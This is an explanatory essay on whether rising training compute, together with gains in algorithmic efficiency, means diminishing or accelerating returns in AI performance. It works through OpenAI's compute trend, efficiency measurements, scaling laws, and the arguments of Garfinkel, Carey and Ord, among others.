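# Does rising compute combined with rising efficiency mean diminishing or accelerating returns in AI performance?

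## Compute, efficiency and what is meant by returns

Training an AI model takes a very large number of additions and multiplications. The count of these operations is called training compute, and researchers use it as a rough measure of the effort behind a model. Since 2012, the training compute of the largest models has grown enormously. Over the same years, researchers have also found ways to reach earlier results with fewer operations, an improvement called algorithmic efficiency. Developers have therefore had more compute and been able to do more with each unit of it. People disagree about whether the performance of AI systems has kept up, and partly about what "keeping up" would mean.

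In May 2018, *AI and Compute*, by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of the AI company OpenAI, reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had risen 300,000-fold since 2012. Two years later, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found a 25-fold gain in efficiency on one task up to 2018 and multiplied the two to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in what they called effective compute. These two findings started the argument about returns. Some readers take the combined figure as a sign that each unit of input yields less and less, since it is hard to name a way in which AI became millions of times better. Others take it as a sign that progress is speeding up, and still others doubt that figures about inputs can settle a question about results.

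### How OpenAI counted compute

Amodei and Hernandez counted the operations that went into training one model. They passed over the speed of a single chip and the capacity of a whole data centre, because they thought compute per model the figure most likely to track how powerful the best models are. Their unit is the petaflop/s-day: 10^15 operations per second, kept up for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. (The usual abbreviation for such operations is FLOP, for floating-point operations.)

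OpenAI estimated the training compute of most systems from the design of the model. AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012, needs about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps to process one image (the forward pass), and each step counts as two operations. Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model, and the two passes together take about three times as many operations as the forward pass alone. AlexNet's training went through 1.2 million images 90 times, so the total is a little under 5 × 10^17 operations, which OpenAI gives as 0.0054 petaflop/s-days.

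Where a publication gave too little detail for such a count, Amodei and Hernandez estimated compute from the hardware. They multiplied the number of chips by the length of the run and the chips' rated speed, assuming that graphics chips did useful arithmetic at about a third of that speed. AlexNet was trained on two chips for five to six days, which gives 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, very close to the direct count.

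They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three for each system. Errors of that size matter little because the range is so wide. Compute rose 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. That is about 18 doublings, which take a little over five years at the 3.4 months per doubling that OpenAI reported. If the estimates at both ends were wrong by a factor of three, in opposite directions, the doubling time would still be between roughly 2.9 and 4.1 months.

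An addendum to OpenAI's analysis extended the series back to 1959 and found a doubling time of about two years before 2012. This roughly matches Moore's law, the doubling of transistor density every two years. At that pace, compute would have grown about sixfold in the five years after AlexNet. Better chips explain only part of the faster growth after 2012. Between 2012 and 2014, most of the results in the series used one to eight graphics chips, and between 2014 and 2016 the large ones used ten to a hundred. Amodei and Hernandez gave most of the credit to researchers who kept finding ways to run more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

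The choice of systems is a bigger weakness than the arithmetic. Amodei and Hernandez based the trend on about 15 systems that were well known and used a lot of compute for their time. Some important work used far less. The 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind later language models, used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, only about fifteen times as much as AlexNet. The trend therefore describes the field's most compute-intensive systems, and a few unusual projects can change it substantially.

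### Later estimates of the compute trend

A larger dataset gave a lower estimate of the growth rate than OpenAI's. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) gathered training compute for 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. They found that compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months from 2010 to 2022. They treated a group of very large models separately, beginning with the Go program AlphaGo in late 2015. These models started at 10 to 100 times the compute of the rest, and their compute then doubled only about every ten months. This last rate is based on 16 systems, and they warned that the apparent slowness might be noise. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, judged in its summary of the paper that analyses built on OpenAI's trend had overstated the speed of growth by about a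 factor of two.

The same split explains why estimates of compute growth disagreed at the time. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov argued that growth had stalled right after *AI and Compute* appeared, because GPT-3, OpenAI's language model and the largest run of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had three years earlier. Sevilla and colleagues replied that both analyses fitted a single line to too few points. The line in *AI and Compute* looked too steep because it ran from ordinary models to the first very large ones, while Lyzhov's looked too flat because it started at AlphaGo Zero, which was already very large.

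Epoch AI returned to the question in 2024 with three times as many estimates, in *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year*. It defined frontier models as those among the ten largest by compute at release, and it excluded AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master from the fit. Most of the compute behind those two went into simulating games to produce training data, and including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower after it. Without them, frontier compute grew about 4.2-fold a year from 2018. Epoch suggested, without much confidence, that before 2018 researchers could scale up on existing hardware because their experiments were small relative to what it could handle, while later growth needed large dedicated clusters.

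Epoch also checked its growth rate against known models. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train in May 2020. Fourfold growth a year from there gives 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25.

Current figures are close to these. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four to six for the annual factor, and lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly a billion times the compute used to train AlexNet.

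| Estimate | Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Largest well-known runs | 2012 to 2018 | about 10x | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Regular-scale | 2010 to 2022 | about 4.3x | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Large-scale | late 2015 to 2022 | about 2.3x | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest at release | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | about 5.8 months |
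| Epoch AI, 2026 | Frontier language models | since 2020 | 5x | 5.2 months |

The revisions don't change the 300,000-fold ratio, because it compares two particular systems, but they matter for judging how well those systems represent the field.

Several factors have increased training compute since 2018. Epoch AI found that the number of chips per run grew about 1.7-fold a year, the length of runs 1.5-fold and the speed of the hardware 1.4-fold. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense and that frontier developers will reach that length around 2027. Compute may then grow more slowly unless they add chips faster. Growth from one model to the next is already less regular than the average trend. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025), each GPT model was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before until GPT-5,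 which would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that developers could train models with about 3,000 times today's compute if fivefold annual growth held until 2030.

### Measuring efficiency on a fixed task

Hernandez and Brown measured algorithmic progress separately from compute by holding performance constant and tracking how the compute needed to reach it had changed. Their target was AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet's five best guesses included the correct label for 79.1% of the test images. They trained a series of later image classifiers from scratch, mostly with public code and its suggested settings, and recorded how many epochs (full passes through the training images) each one took to match that accuracy. They calculated the compute each one needed by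 multiplying the number of operations per image by the number of images per epoch and the number of epochs.

By their count, AlexNet took 90 epochs at 0.77 billion operations per image, and EfficientNet-b0, a 2019 design, took 4 epochs at 0.39 billion. Both saw the same number of images per epoch, so their training compute can be compared by multiplying epochs by operations per image. This gives 69.3 for AlexNet and 1.56 for EfficientNet-b0, which means AlexNet used about 44 times as much compute.

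| Model | Year | Saving in epochs | Saving in operations per epoch | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11x | 0.38x | 4.3x |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 8.2x | 1.35x | 11x |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 3.8x | 5.5x | 21x |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5x | 5.5x | 25x |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22x | 2.0x | 44x |

The models reduced training compute in different ways. GoogLeNet used more than twice as much compute per image as AlexNet but needed far fewer passes over the training data, while the ShuffleNets gained mostly by using little compute per image. The table lists only successive record holders. It omits VGG-11, for instance, which ended up more accurate than AlexNet but needed nearly 40% more compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy. Over the seven years to 2019, the efficiency record improved 44-fold, which Hernandez and Brown give as a doubling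 every 16 months. Moore's law would have yielded an 11-fold improvement over the same period.

Discussions of this work cite efficiency gains of both 25-fold and 44-fold, which differ only in their end date. The 25-fold gain runs to 2018, when ShuffleNet v2 was the most efficient model at AlexNet's level, and the 44-fold gain runs to 2019, when EfficientNet came out. The 300,000-fold rise in compute also ran to 2018, so it should be compared with the 25-fold gain.

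The measured 44-fold efficiency gain depends on training choices and on what is counted. Hernandez and Brown found that changing only the schedule by which training adjustments shrink over time often raised measured efficiency two- to fourfold. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs, and stopping there would have reduced the measured gain to 30-fold. Two other factors make the gain look smaller than it was: nobody had tuned the later models to reach a low accuracy quickly, and the count leaves out savings from less precise arithmetic. The figure also covers only the final training run, so it excludes the compute used in the automated search over many designs that produced EfficientNet.

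The rate was much the same for a harder target, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger classifier from 2015. The compute needed to reach it fell tenfold in four years, with efficiency doubling every 17 months. Within ImageNet, the rate therefore does not seem to depend much on how hard the target is. It may well depend on the task. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three later estimates for language models, which imply that the compute needed halves every six to eight months.

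### Effective compute

Effective compute is the amount of training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since 2012, which expresses it in constant 2012 units. When OpenAI announced its efficiency result, it compared this to adjusting dollars for inflation, since a fixed amount of compute could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012.

Hernandez and Brown define effective compute as the amount that would have been needed to scale up the models of 2012 until they matched the systems of 2018. Scaling up may include more compute, more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), enough extra data to go with them and some tuning, but "nothing more clever than that". If the new methods need 25 times fewer operations than the old ones, and the new runs use 300,000 times more operations, the old methods would have needed 25 × 300,000 = 7.5 million times the compute of 2012.

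The combined 7.5 million-fold increase equals about 23 doublings, of which 18 came from more compute and fewer than five from greater efficiency.

The 7.5 million is an order-of-magnitude estimate, and Hernandez and Brown called this part of their paper more speculative than the rest. Its weakness is that the two factors come from different tasks. The 300,000-fold increase in compute is well measured but ends at a program that plays Go, while the 25-fold gain in efficiency comes from classifying photographs. Hernandez and Brown restricted the claim to training runs near the largest size of 2018, for which the 300,000 holds by definition. They had no such solution for the 25, but judged that it was more likely too low than too high. They had found a 61-fold gain in three years in machine translation, and their few figures for Go and the video game Dota 2 also pointed to faster improvement.

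### Return per unit, return per doubling and pace

"Returns" can refer to several quantities, which need not rise or fall together. The return per unit is the performance gained from one more FLOP or one more dollar. The return per doubling is the performance gained each time compute doubles. Pace is the performance gained per year, regardless of the inputs used.

Suppose a developer doubles its training compute every year and its models gain 10 points on some test each time.

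| Year | Compute (units) | Score | Gain over the year | Gain per added unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | | |
| 1 | 200 | 60 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 400 | 70 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 800 | 80 | 10 | 0.025 |

The return per unit of compute halves every year, while the pace stays at 10 points a year and the return per doubling stays at 10 points. Someone paying for the compute could reasonably describe these returns as diminishing, even though scores improve steadily. If the developer began to double its compute every six months, the pace would rise to 20 points a year, but the return per unit at a given scale would not change.

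The measured return also depends on the unit of input and on what is being doubled. On Epoch AI's dashboard, training compute grows fivefold a year but training costs grow only 3.5-fold, so a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute each year and the return per dollar falls more slowly than the return per FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency had also doubled every year in the example, effective compute would have quadrupled annually. The same 10-point gain would then have taken one doubling of training compute but two doublings of effective compute, or 5 points per doubling.

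The test score is the most misleading part of the table, because equal gains in accuracy can reflect very different reductions in error. Hernandez and Brown point out that a rise from 94.99% to 99.99% is much more impressive than one from 89% to 94%, though each is five points. The first makes errors about 500 times rarer, while the second cuts them by less than half.

### The scaling law

Researchers who study compute and performance often work with error instead of a score, and fit a curve called a scaling law. A common form is

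error = floor + a × C^(−b)

Here C is the training compute. The error usually measures how badly a language model predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen. The floor is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, since no model can predict every word a person will write. The number a sets the size of the removable error, the part above the floor, and b sets how quickly that part shrinks as C grows. With a floor of zero, the formula is a plain power law. Hernandez and Brown cite 2020 work by Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, who found that language models' error follows a power law in compute over several orders of magnitude.

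Each doubling of C multiplies the removable error by 2^(−b). If b = 0.1, a value chosen only to make the arithmetic easy, a doubling removes about 7% of the remaining removable error, and halving that error takes ten doublings, or 1,024 times the compute. The percentage removed by each doubling stays constant, but the absolute amount shrinks slowly, so the tenth doubling removes a little over half as much error as the first. The return per FLOP falls much faster, because the tenth doubling also adds 512 times as much compute as the first, and each added operation therefore removes less than 1/900 as much error.

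If a new method cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, effective compute can replace C in the formula without changing a or b. With b still at 0.1, a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute would reduce the removable error to about a fifth of its starting value. The formula relates compute only to prediction error, so other evidence is needed to estimate how much more a model can do after that reduction.

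## The case that returns are diminishing

OpenAI cited the 300,000-fold rise in compute as a reason to prepare for systems far beyond those of 2018. Greg Brockman, then its chief technology officer, used the trend to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, might plausibly arrive soon. Ben Garfinkel pointed out in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* that the same data can support the opposite forecast. His essay, revised in February 2019, appeared on the blog of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI.

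### Garfinkel's argument

By 2018, observers had seen programs learn to recognise photographs, translate text and beat champions at Go. OpenAI's analysis changed only what they knew about how much compute that progress had taken. If compute had grown much faster than they believed, they had overestimated the return on each increase in compute.

They had also overestimated how long the growth in compute could last, because faster growth costs more to sustain. Garfinkel combined these two corrections with OpenAI's own premise that compute was one of the main drivers of progress. Together they imply that progress should slow fairly soon, and that the systems that exist then will be less capable than people had hoped.

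To see the size of the correction, suppose an observer had assumed that AI compute followed Moore's law, doubling every two years. OpenAI noted that this rate would have given only a sevenfold increase over the period. The table divides the same progress by the number of doublings the observer would count before and after learning the true figures.

| What the observer counts | Growth | Doublings | Share of the progress per doubling |
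|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, assuming a two-year doubling | 7x | 2.8 | 36% |
| Compute, as OpenAI measured it | 300,000x | 18.2 | 5.5% |
| Effective compute, with the 25-fold efficiency gain | 7.5 million x | 22.8 | 4.4% |

An observer who learns how much compute actually grew would lower their estimate of the return per doubling by a factor of about 6.5. Counting efficiency gains as well lowers it by a factor of about eight, although that comparison assumes the observer had expected no such gains.

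The correction changes the forecast only if growth in compute slows. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, each doubling is worth less but there are more of them. If compute had gone back to doubling every two years in 2018, the observer's old belief would have implied that the field could repeat its progress since 2012 in under six years. With the true count, it would take 18.2 doublings, or 36 years, assuming every doubling is worth the same. If efficiency also kept doubling every 16 months, as Hernandez and Brown measured, it would take about 18 years. Garfinkel's pessimism about progress therefore depends heavily on his claim that the growth in compute could not last.

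### The comparison with other sciences

Garfinkel regarded the pessimistic reading as the default because people already apply it to other fields. The pharmaceutical industry worries about "Eroom's law" (Moore spelled backwards), the observation that new drugs have arrived at a steady rate although research spending has grown exponentially and the tools have become far more powerful. He also cited *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2018 paper by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which discusses agriculture and semiconductor manufacturing similarly. In these fields, people nearly always see fast-growing inputs as a reason to worry about future progress. Garfinkel thought anyone who sees them as good news in AI should explain why AI is different.

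The comparison is good evidence that the return per unit of input tends to fall, but weaker evidence for a slowdown. Chipmakers kept up Moore's law for decades by putting more and more research into it, even though each unit of research yielded less.

### Carey's prediction about spending

Ryan Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) estimated when the growth in compute would become unaffordable. The compute used in the largest runs was growing about tenfold a year, while the price of compute fell tenfold only every four to twelve years, so the cost of the largest run was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero, including preliminary experiments, at around $10 million.

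Carey then estimated the most anyone could spend. Amazon and Google each had research budgets of about $20 billion a year, so he took that as the limit for a private company. The trend would reach it in roughly four years. The US government might spend $200 billion, which is 1% of GDP, the same share it spent at the height of the Manhattan Project. That would extend the trend to five or six years. If specialised chips made compute a thousand times cheaper on top of the usual improvement, the trend could last three or four years more. Carey concluded that the trend would end within 3.5 to 10 years unless AI transformed the economy first. Brockman had told a House committee that he expected the trend to continue for another five years, which Carey called a bold prediction.

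The trend ended much sooner than Carey's limits required. He calculated that the largest training run would reach about 10^27 FLOP by the time a private company hit its limit, around 2022. GPT-4 used about a fiftieth of 10^27 FLOP in 2023, and Grok 4 used about half of 10^27 FLOP in 2025. Carey had called his figures upper bounds and allowed that growth might stop earlier. He had also relied on OpenAI's trend, which was too steep according to later estimates.

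Garfinkel was right that the growth in training compute from 2012 to 2018 was unsustainable, but he suggested that Moore's law might then take over and the largest runs would grow slowly. Training compute has instead grown four- to fivefold a year, still several times faster than Moore's law. From AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4 it rose about 3,000-fold in just under eight years, doubling every eight months.

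### Was progress observed well enough to hold it fixed?

Garfinkel's argument treats past progress as known and revises only the estimate of returns. *On AI and Compute*, a March 2019 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions that step. It defines capability as compute multiplied by the effectiveness of algorithms. OpenAI's figure for compute growth is about 43,000 times the sevenfold increase expected under Moore's law. If observers know capability exactly, they have to lower their estimate of algorithmic effectiveness by the same factor. If they know it only roughly, they can lower that estimate by less, raise their estimate of capability, and conclude that AI was further along than it looked.

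This weakens Garfinkel's conclusion but doesn't reverse it. The author agreed that lowering the estimate of algorithms was probably the right default, and claimed only "some leeway" to raise the estimate of capability. A commenter on the essay added that the argument gives a reason to expect advanced AI later only to people who had extrapolated from the progress they saw without knowing how fast compute was growing.

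### Thresholds

Past returns would be a poor guide if the most valuable abilities appeared only above a certain amount of compute. Garfinkel wrote in a note that such an argument would need three steps. Someone would have to estimate how much compute it takes to match the human brain, using evidence unrelated to recent progress, then show that AI developers would reach that amount before growth stopped and that having it would be nearly enough to produce human-level systems. He doubted that anyone could do all three convincingly. Even if someone did, he thought the OpenAI data would only bring the expected date forward, perhaps from ten years away to five.

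Carey had begun the first two steps. His milestone was the compute needed to simulate a human brain for eighteen years. He reasoned that, with this much compute, an AI with an equally good learning algorithm and similar data could learn what an eighteen-year-old has learned. The median of the available brain estimates put this at about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. *On AI and Compute* favoured lower estimates, which count only the useful computation in a brain and not the cost of simulating its biology, and arrived at about 10^25 FLOP. It forecast a run of that size within five years even if growth slowed.

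Both milestones have held up fairly well as predictions about hardware. GPT-4 passed 10^25 FLOP four years after the essay, and Grok 4 came close to Carey's median. The last step is harder to defend because Carey assumed a learning algorithm as efficient as the brain's, and nobody knows how far current methods fall short of that. His collected brain estimates also span more than eleven orders of magnitude, so we can't use them to tell whether a particular model is above or below the threshold.

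A threshold could still make later gains look larger than earlier ones. *On AI and Compute* places AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess, at about the level of a blackbird by neuron count. On that scale, the remaining steps up to a human brain should produce more striking abilities than all the steps before. One commenter replied that a blackbird is much more impressive than AlphaZero, since it copes with the real world and can't practise on millions of games. If the commenter is right, the algorithms of the time did less with their compute than a bird does, which is closer to Garfinkel's view.

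### The scaling-law version

Garfinkel could only calculate the average progress per doubling over one period. Scaling laws give the return at each model size, and Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, uses them to make a similar case in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. He starts from the language-model law that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues fitted in 2020. Its exponent b is 0.05, half the value in the earlier worked example, so halving the error takes 20 doublings of compute, or about a million times as much.

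Ord finds the same pattern in well-known models. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 used about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Each improvement was noticeable, but Ord argues that in most fields, a method that needed 70 times the resources for each noticeable improvement would be considered a failure.

Better algorithms don't change this, in his view. A method that saves the same factor of compute at every scale lowers the constant in front of the power law but leaves b alone, so the next halving takes as many doublings as the last one. Ord uses estimates from Epoch AI in which compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic progress divides the compute needed by three. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year. With b at 0.05, this lowers the error by about 12% a year, and halving it takes about five and a half years. The pace is steady as long as both inputs keep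 growing exponentially. (A method that saved more at larger scales would raise b, and this part of Ord's argument would not apply to it.)

*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, considers what happens if AI investment stops growing as a share of the economy. Better algorithms would still multiply effective compute by three each year and cheaper hardware by 1.4, which together give a tenfold increase every 1.6 years. Given Ord's exponent, halving the error would then take nearly ten years. Progress would be markedly slower, though far from halted. This estimate assumes that researchers could keep finding better algorithms without ever-larger budgets for experiments.

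Ord also cites the later scaling study known as Chinchilla, in which error falls more slowly than a power law predicts, and takes this as a sign of even worse returns. Part of the slowdown may come from the floor in the study's formula, which is the error that can't be removed. Halving the total error gets harder as a model approaches that floor, even if the removable error keeps shrinking at the usual rate.

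### Earlier figures from image recognition

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, had already reached a similar conclusion from 1,058 research papers. For ImageNet, they compared each model's error rate with the number of operations it needs for one pass through the network. They found that compute rose with about the ninth power of performance, defined as the inverse of the error rate, with a 95% interval from the 7th to the 13.9th power. At the ninth power, halving the error takes 2^9, or 512, times the compute.

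Thompson and colleagues compared this with a theoretical best case. A very flexible network needs more parameters as its training data grow, and training compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of examples, so compute rises with the square of the number of examples. The error falls, at best, with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many examples and sixteen times the compute. They thought the gap between this factor of 16 and the observed 512 might mean that much better methods exist.

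For most other tasks, few papers reported the operations per pass, so they estimated compute from the chips used and the length of training.

| Task and measure of compute | Power of performance | Compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical best case | 4 | 16x |
| Question answering, hardware | 7.7 | about 200x |
| ImageNet, operations per pass | 9 | 512x |
| ImageNet, hardware | about 14 | about 16,000x |
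| Language modelling, training compute (Ord) | 20 | about 1 million x |
| Object detection, name recognition and translation, hardware | about 50 | about 10^15x |

The rows use different kinds of error and different measures of compute, so their order means little. The ImageNet figures also compare models of different designs, whereas a scaling law tracks one design as it grows. Compute accounted for less than half (43%) of the variation in these models' performance.

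Forecasts depend heavily on the exponent. Thompson and colleagues estimated that reducing the best ImageNet error from 11.5% to 5% would take about 100,000 times more compute and cost about $100 billion on 2020 hardware. That increase in compute matches an exponent of 14, while an exponent of nine gives only about 1,800 times more. They did not expect anyone to spend that much, and offered the projection to show how much efficiency would have to improve. In their data, three years of better algorithms were worth a tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, algorithms alone would take about 15 years to supply a 100,000-fold gain, or about ten years to supply an 1,800-fold gain. They also warned that finding better algorithms might itself require more compute.

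### What a smaller error is worth

Smaller and smaller reductions in error can still be worth paying for. In an example from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, raising the compute budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to about 75%. On the same projection, a budget of $1 billion would bring the pass rate to 80%, and $1 trillion would bring it to 90%.

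These are sharply diminishing returns in pass rates. But if a job needs ten such programs to all be correct, and failures are independent, the chance of success is about 1% at a 65% pass rate, 6% at 75% and 35% at 90%. CSET likewise notes that a relatively small improvement may unlock a valuable or dangerous capability. Projecting from spending alone also has limits, since users had already beaten the pass rates in CSET's figures by finding cleverer ways to apply existing models.

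Ord accepts much of this. He thinks the financial return on AI might grow faster than the spending on it, even while error falls very slowly. That would explain why a few companies invest as much as they can. His claim is about the technical return on resources, which he considers poor and very predictable.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

Ord later extended the argument to two newer uses of compute, reinforcement learning and inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely. Inference is running a finished model, which takes more compute when the model reasons for longer before answering. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord compared the two using charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model.

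On a hard mathematics test for secondary-school students, 100 times more inference compute raised o1's accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times more compute. The next model, o3, improved at roughly the same rate during training, with accuracy rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

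Developers could do this because they started from a very small base. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning between o1 and o3 might have raised the total cost of training by less than a tenth. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as the initial training on text, as appeared to be the case with xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, another tenfold increase makes the whole run 5.5 times larger. Ord estimated that a gain comparable to the step from one GPT generation to the next would take a million times more reinforcement learning, which is more than anyone could supply. He expected room for perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability.

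Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions how much these charts can support. The charts contain few data points, all from two models by one company, and the slope depends on the training method. In one study at much smaller scales, a newer method gained more than twice as much accuracy per tenfold increase in compute as an older one. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of the budget. So the 10,000-fold figure describes o1 and o3 reasonably well but may not apply to later models.

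Inference raises a separate problem because developers pay for it every time someone uses the model. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord examined a chart from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete by how long a person would need. He divided the cost of a task by that time to get an hourly rate. Grok 4 cost about 40 cents an hour at its cheapest and $13 where its performance began to level off. On the longest tasks it could manage, o3 cost $350 an hour, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Models that could handle longer tasks tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this moderate evidence because the chart covered few models and METR had only estimated the prices of OpenAI's models.

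High costs at release may not last. Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year, but cautions that small, cheap models tend to do better on tests than in practice. A task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it might cost $5,000 after a year.

Ryan Greenblatt, in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026), objected that larger tasks also cost more when people do them. He would count only a rise in cost relative to human labour as evidence that progress depends on heavier spending, and he suspected that most of the progress in 2025 had come without such a rise. Ord replied that the real curves looked even better at low budgets than the invented ones Greenblatt had used as an illustration. At those budgets, the length of task that some models can complete grows as roughly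 the fifth power of compute, so returns increase at first and diminish only as spending rises further.

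## The case that progress is accelerating

Ord argues that each doubling of compute improves performance only a little. The more optimistic reading rests on how quickly those doublings happen. Developers have more compute every year and get more out of each unit, and the two gains multiply.

Hernandez and Brown thought their results justified "a modest update" towards faster short-term progress at the edge of what AI can do. They thought the long-term update could be large, but only if efficiency kept improving at a similar rate on the tasks people care about, and they declined to predict whether it would.

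### Multiplying two exponentials

When two exponentially growing quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add. If compute doubles every 3.4 months, it grows by 0.294 doublings a month. If efficiency doubles every 16 months, it adds another 0.0625. Effective compute, the product of the two, therefore grows by 0.357 doublings a month, or one every 2.8 months.

With both trends combined, effective compute grows faster than it would from compute alone, but the growth isn't accelerating, because the doubling time is still 2.8 months at the end of the period. If each doubling of effective compute added 10 points to a test score, the score would rise by about 35 points every year with compute alone and 43 with both trends. Current estimates give a similar rate. Compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, doubling every 3.1 months.

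Efficiency would matter more if growth in compute slowed. While compute doubled every 3.4 months, efficiency shortened the combined doubling time by only about 0.6 months. If compute went back to doubling every two years, efficiency gains at the old rate would account for 60% of the combined growth.

Hernandez and Brown cited commercial software for a class of optimisation problems related to linear programming as evidence that such gains can last. On fixed hardware, it doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years. (The benchmark's designer ran a company that sells such software, so he had a reason to show large gains.) But the growth was steady, with no sign that the doublings were getting closer together.

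### The Colliding Exponentials of AI

*The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, an essay posted on LessWrong in 2020, multiplied three trends together and projected them to 2030. It started from the 16-month efficiency doubling, which gives roughly a 160-fold gain over the decade, and widened this to a range of 100-fold to 1,000-fold. It forecast that the largest training runs would cost $1 billion to $10 billion by 2030, up from a few million dollars in 2020.

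| Trend, 2020 to 2030 | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 100x | 1,000x |
| Bigger budgets | 1,000x | 10,000x |
| Better hardware | 8x | 13x |
| All three multiplied | 800,000x | 130 million x |
| Implied doubling time | 6.1 months | 4.5 months |

The last row, which is not in the essay, shows that the essay forecast a slowdown. By OpenAI's figures, effective compute had doubled every 2.8 months, and even the high estimate has it doubling only every 4.5 months. The essay's author, like Carey, had recognized that spending couldn't keep growing at its old rate. The totals are still very large because exponential growth compounds over ten years, even at a falling rate.

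Training compute has so far grown faster than projected. Projected budgets and hardware together imply 8,000 to 130,000 times more training compute by 2030, or 90 to 360 times more by 2025 at a steady pace, but Grok 4 used about 1,700 times as much as GPT-3.

Efficiency is the more doubtful part. One commenter objected that speed-ups on tasks researchers have already solved don't generalise to new ones, and the author later added a note that they felt "less confident and bullish about algorithmic progress". The author also deleted a projection of GPT-3's test results after other commenters showed that it misjudged the gains from extra compute. The remaining comparison is with a very rough estimate by the writer Gwern, who calculated that GPT-3 would need 2.2 million times more compute to predict text as well as a person. His figure falls inside the projected range, but he called the extrapolation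 irresponsible.

### Cheaper experiments

Effective compute accelerates only if the growth rate of compute or of efficiency rises. This happened with compute around 2010, when its doubling time fell from about 20 months to about six. Sustained acceleration requires a feedback loop in which earlier progress speeds up later progress.

In one such loop, better algorithms let researchers test more ideas on the same machines. In the Forethought report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) imagine improvements that would let any researcher with a laptop train experimental systems the size of GPT-3. The potential saving is large because experiments use most of the compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final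 training runs.

The saving shrinks if experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. Suppose an experiment is useful only if it uses at least 1% as much compute as the largest run. When the largest run grows fivefold, the minimum compute for a useful experiment also grows fivefold. A developer whose total compute has grown fivefold can therefore run no more of these experiments than before.

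Cunningham and colleagues treat the effect of past efficiency gains on later ones as a separate feedback loop. This loop causes acceleration only if a 1% increase in efficiency raises the amount of new efficiency that researchers add each year by more than 1%. They report that historical studies of software and AI found an increase of less than 1%. So past gains, including experiments that need less compute, don't seem to be enough to cause acceleration by themselves.

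### The effect of efficiency on spending

In a second feedback loop, efficiency gains can lead developers to spend more on compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute used for comparable models. An Epoch AI essay written shortly afterwards argued, for two reasons, that developers would respond by spending more on chips, although many commentators had concluded that they would spend less.

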